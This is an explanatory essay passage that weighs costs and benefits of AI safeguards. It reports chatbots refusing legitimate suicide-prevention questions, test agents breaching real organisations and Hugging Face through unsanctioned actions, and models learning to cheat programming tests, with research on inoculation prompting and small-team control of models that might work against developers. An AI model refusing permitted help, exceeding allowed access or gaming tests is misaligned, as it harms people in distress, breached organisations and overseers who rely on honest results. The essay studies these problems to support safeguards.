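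But a cautious model can burden the people it is meant to protect. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) describes how RAND, an American research organisation, compared three chatbots. Gemini did not directly answer when asked how many people die by suicide in the United States each year, and ChatGPT declined to name the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts. Wrongly refusing such a request could leave a person in distress without help.

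Crisis detection has a different problem, which is that most of the users flagged may not be in crisis. OpenAI points out that if a disease affects 1 in 10,000 people, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose a detector flags 95 percent of users who show signs of suicidal planning and 1 percent of everyone else. If 0.15 percent of users show such signs, only about 1 in 8 of the users it flags will show them.

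*An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) projects how this share changes with the frequency of crisis messages. It reports 82 false alarms and 43 missed crises on its test messages, but those counts don't carry over to an ordinary chatbot. OpenAI finds signs of suicidal thoughts or intent in only 0.05 percent of messages, so a detector would have far more harmless messages to flag by mistake.

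Whether a 1 in 8 chance is high enough depends on how the developer responds to the alarm. Suppose showing a helpline number does $20 of good on average for someone at risk and causes 10 cents' worth of annoyance to anyone who sees it. Showing it is then worthwhile if the chance that the person is at risk is above 1 in 200. Alerting a relative might do $500 of good for someone at risk but $100 of harm through lost privacy and upset whether or not the person is at risk, so the chance would have to be above 1 in 5. A developer should therefore show the helpline number whenever the detector flags someone, but shouldn't alert a relative on that evidence alone.

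In May 2026, OpenAI began letting adults nominate a friend, relative or caregiver to receive such alerts, according to its *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). IT Brief UK reports that an alert requires automated detection and a human reviewer's agreement. In the example, if reviewers confirm 90 percent of correct alarms and reject 90 percent of false ones, a confirmed alarm has a 56 percent chance of being correct, up from 1 in 8 before review and well above 1 in 5. OpenAI also limits the damage from mistakes by telling the user before it sends an alert and giving the contact only a general warning. It concedes that an alert may not always reflect what the user is experiencing.

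Missed crises are harder to count than false alarms. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) audited Ash, a mental health chatbot, for conversations in which someone was at risk but Ash gave no crisis resources. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations, and the audit used the rule of three to put an upper bound on the rate of misses, which is 0.5 percent for a sample of that size.

The same method would reveal little about a general chatbot. If 0.15 percent of its conversations involved suicidal planning, a random sample of 600 would contain about one of them. Even if a detector missed every such conversation, there would be a 41 percent chance that the sample contained none and so showed no misses. Reviewers therefore also need to look where misses are more likely. The Ash audit did this by examining conversations that a separate AI model had flagged but the chatbot's own safety classifier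 had not.

### Agents that reach real systems

When developers test an agent's hacking skills, they let it attack computers that should have no connection to the outside world. In 2026, some of these tests reached real targets. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the breaches happened in misconfigured tests dating back to April. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during another test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The UK AI Security Institute recorded unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs under permissive settings.

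The institute's figures give a rate of unsanctioned actions of 8.2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 4 to 15 percent. That rate isn't the risk of a breach in an ordinary test, because it applies to permissive settings and not every unsanctioned action is a breach. The Hugging Face figures don't give that risk either, because the 700 agents exchanged messages and took part in a single attack, which counts as one failure rather than 700 independent ones.

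Three organisations were breached, but we don't know how many comparable tests ended without a breach, so we can't calculate a rate. Without a rate, nobody can estimate the expected harm per test, compare one developer's record with another's, or tell whether a new precaution has reduced the risk.

It is sometimes possible to decide without the missing number. Before each run, a short program could try to contact an outside address from within the test environment, and stop the run if it succeeded. Suppose a breach does $1 million of damage, and the check would prevent 90 percent of breaches caused by a faulty set-up. The action threshold is 1 breach in 1.8 million runs if the check is automated and costs 50 cents per run, or 1 in 45,000 if an engineer does it by hand for $20. The table shows which version would be worthwhile if three breaches had occurred, for different total numbers of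 runs.

| Runs in which three breaches occurred | Risk per run | Automated check, 50 cents | Manual check, $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | Worthwhile | Worthwhile |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | Worthwhile | Worthwhile |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 330,000 | Worthwhile | Not worthwhile |
| 10,000,000 | 1 in 3.3 million | Not worthwhile | Not worthwhile |

The automated check is worthwhile unless there were more than 5.4 million runs. A developer who doesn't know the exact number can still be fairly confident of staying below that. The manual check breaks even at 135,000 runs, so the developer would need a much better estimate.

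Assuming that the check removes 90 percent of the risk is reasonable only for tests that somebody has connected to the internet by mistake. An agent might find a flaw in a properly isolated environment an hour after the check has passed. If most breaches happened that way and the check removed only 10 percent of the risk, the check's threshold would rise to 1 in 200,000. The developer would then get more protection from monitoring the agent during the run and cutting its connection at the first sign of trouble.

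### Asking for bad behaviour during training

Some failures start in training, when a model learns from faulty examples. Suppose a programming exercise asks for the smallest prime number that divides a given number, and the only test uses 10. A program that always answers 2 passes the test but is wrong for every odd number. A model trained on many such solutions may learn to cheat in the same way. Correcting all the examples could be expensive, and developers may be unable to find every fault.

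Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, propose leaving the faulty solutions in place and changing the instructions. In each training exercise, they explicitly ask for code that passes the given test and fails on everything else, an instruction that is absent when people later use the model. The researchers argue that a model that already cheats when told to doesn't have to change much to reproduce the cheating examples, so training puts less pressure on it to cheat when nobody has asked.

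The researchers tried the method in four settings. In one, they trained a small model entirely on cheating code. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote more correct programs than before training, apparently because it still learned to write code and follow instructions. In another, the training data falsely suggested that restaurant reviews mentioning the atmosphere were always favourable. The best instruction prevented most of the resulting loss of accuracy. In the other two settings, the method made a model less likely to agree with a user's wrong answer in mathematics, and reduced harassment by a model trained on hostile replies from an internet forum.

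The exact wording of the instruction can matter a great deal. In the mathematics experiment, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond" that way. Developers can look for a good instruction by testing which one makes the untrained model misbehave most. Instructions that caused more misbehavior in this test tended to work better in training, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in the four settings, but the correlation is too weak to rely on without checking the trained model.

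Adding a sentence to each training example takes almost no effort, so whether the method is worth using depends on its side effects. Wichers and colleagues report that it sometimes made models more willing to comply with harmful requests, and that longer training sometimes weakened the method's effect. They had not tested it in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards instead of examples. A developer also has to know which fault to name, so the method can't prevent an entirely unforeseen one.

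Researchers also disagree about whether the method removes the fault or hides it. One view is that the instruction explains the bad examples, so the model never develops a habit of cheating. The other is that the model learns to cheat just as thoroughly but ties the habit to the instruction, so something similar could bring it back. Both views predict good behaviour when the instruction is absent, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them. Putting the instruction back is a better test, but only if the results are compared with those of an untreated model, because an instruction to cheat can make that model cheat too. In informal experiments on a mid-sized model, restoring the training instruction brought back much of what the model had learned, which gives some support to the second view.

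A hidden fault does little harm if it appears only when someone explicitly asks the model to cheat, because that person wants the cheating. It is more dangerous if innocent wording can trigger it, such as a harmless remark in a company's standing instructions to the model. An instruction that describes the fault is therefore probably safer than an unrelated sentence, even if both suppress it equally well in ordinary tests.

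Suppose the method reduces cheating from 20 tasks in 1,000 to 5. If complying with a harmful request is 100 times as bad as cheating on a task, the benefit disappears once the method causes one extra case of harmful compliance in about 6,700 tasks. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 20,000 trials with no harmful compliance to rule out a rate that high. The safeguard itself is nearly free, so most of its cost comes from testing for side effects.

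The method is easiest to justify when the fault is known and common, because the benefit is then large enough to weigh against an uncertain side effect. For a fault that occurs once in a million tasks, the benefit would be so small that even a tiny side effect would outweigh it.

### Letting a model leave a conversation

Developers who use inoculation prompting can observe the fault they want to prevent, but Anthropic has also adopted a safeguard against a harm that may not exist. In August 2025, it let two of its models end conversations in its chat apps when users persistently abuse them or demand harmful material. Its *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (2025) says the company is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning whether their interests matter for their own sake. It argues that low-cost steps to protect their welfare are justified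 in case they do.

Anthropic cited tests in which the model showed a pattern of apparent distress when users sought harmful content, and tended to end such conversations when it could. The model should end a conversation only if the user asks it to, or as a last resort after trying to redirect the user. The user can then start another conversation immediately, or edit an earlier message and continue from there.

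Suppose that letting a model leave an abusive conversation annoys the user for about a minute, and that if the model can suffer, continuing would be as bad as 600 such minutes. If leaving prevents all of that suffering, the action threshold is a 1 in 600 chance that the model can suffer from the abuse. Someone who thinks the chance is 1 percent should let it leave, and someone who thinks it is 1 in 100,000 should not. Current tests can't settle who is right. The figure of 600 is also a guess, but the example shows that a person can support the safeguard while thinking the model very probably feels nothing.

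But leaving a conversation might not help the model. Its apparent preference could be a product of its training, and nobody knows whether ending a conversation relieves it, harms it or does neither. The probability to compare with the threshold is therefore the chance that leaving helps minus the chance that it does equal harm. If those chances are 1 percent and 0.9 percent, the difference is 1 in 1,000, which is below the threshold. Anthropic's tests give some reason to think that leaving is more likely to help than to harm, but they are weak evidence about feelings.

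Letting a model end abusive conversations may also burden users with more than a minute of annoyance. Publicity about the feature could persuade people that chatbots have feelings, including people already too attached to one. OpenAI estimates that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. Someone in a crisis might also be abusive, and ending the conversation would then cut them off from help. Anthropic tells its models not to end a conversation when a user may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others, but a model can misjudge that risk, as crisis detectors do.

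Other critics could say that letting a model leave a few extreme conversations does too little, because if it really can suffer, most of its possible suffering would remain. That is an argument about whether, or under what conditions, developers should run such models, not an argument against letting a model leave while they are running it.

### Measures that nobody will object to

The resources a safeguard needs can also decide whether a company adopts it at all. In *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, imagines ten employees who worry about models that might work against their developer. Their company is in a rush and doesn't take this danger seriously, but it lets them build what they like as long as tolerating them is easier than firing them. Their safeguards therefore have to use little computing, which Shlegeris puts at perhaps 3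 percent of the company's total, and must hardly affect how anyone else works, because the company will remove any safeguard that slows down another team.

Shlegeris concludes that researchers should start developing methods now that a small team could run by itself, and that outsiders should help by producing work that such a team can use. He thinks ten thoughtful people could reduce the risk substantially.

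Some commenters under the essay doubt this. One argues that almost anything useful the team does would change other people's work, and expects it to get about 0.3 percent of the computing rather than 3 percent. He accepts that the team could monitor how colleagues use the company's models and review the records afterwards, since this wouldn't delay anyone much. Another commenter suggests safeguards that improve the product, such as catching attempts to get round its restrictions, because the company would then have its own reason to keep them.

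The team should still weigh how much harm a measure prevents, not just how little trouble it causes. Suppose one measure takes an hour of other people's time a year and prevents $1,000 of expected harm, while another takes 100 hours and prevents $1 million. Even if there is a 90 percent chance that the company will remove the second measure before it does any good, trying it prevents $100,000 of harm on average. The team should try the second measure first, unless a failed attempt would use up the goodwill it needs for everything else.

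A low burden is also no evidence that a safeguard works. A safeguard that removes none of the risk is not worth using, however high the risk. The instructions to GPT-4o in the British trial would have met both of Shlegeris's conditions, since they cost almost nothing and made no work for anyone else. A team that adopted them without measuring their effect could have believed the chatbot was safer, and might have felt less need for the classifier that did catch harmful replies.
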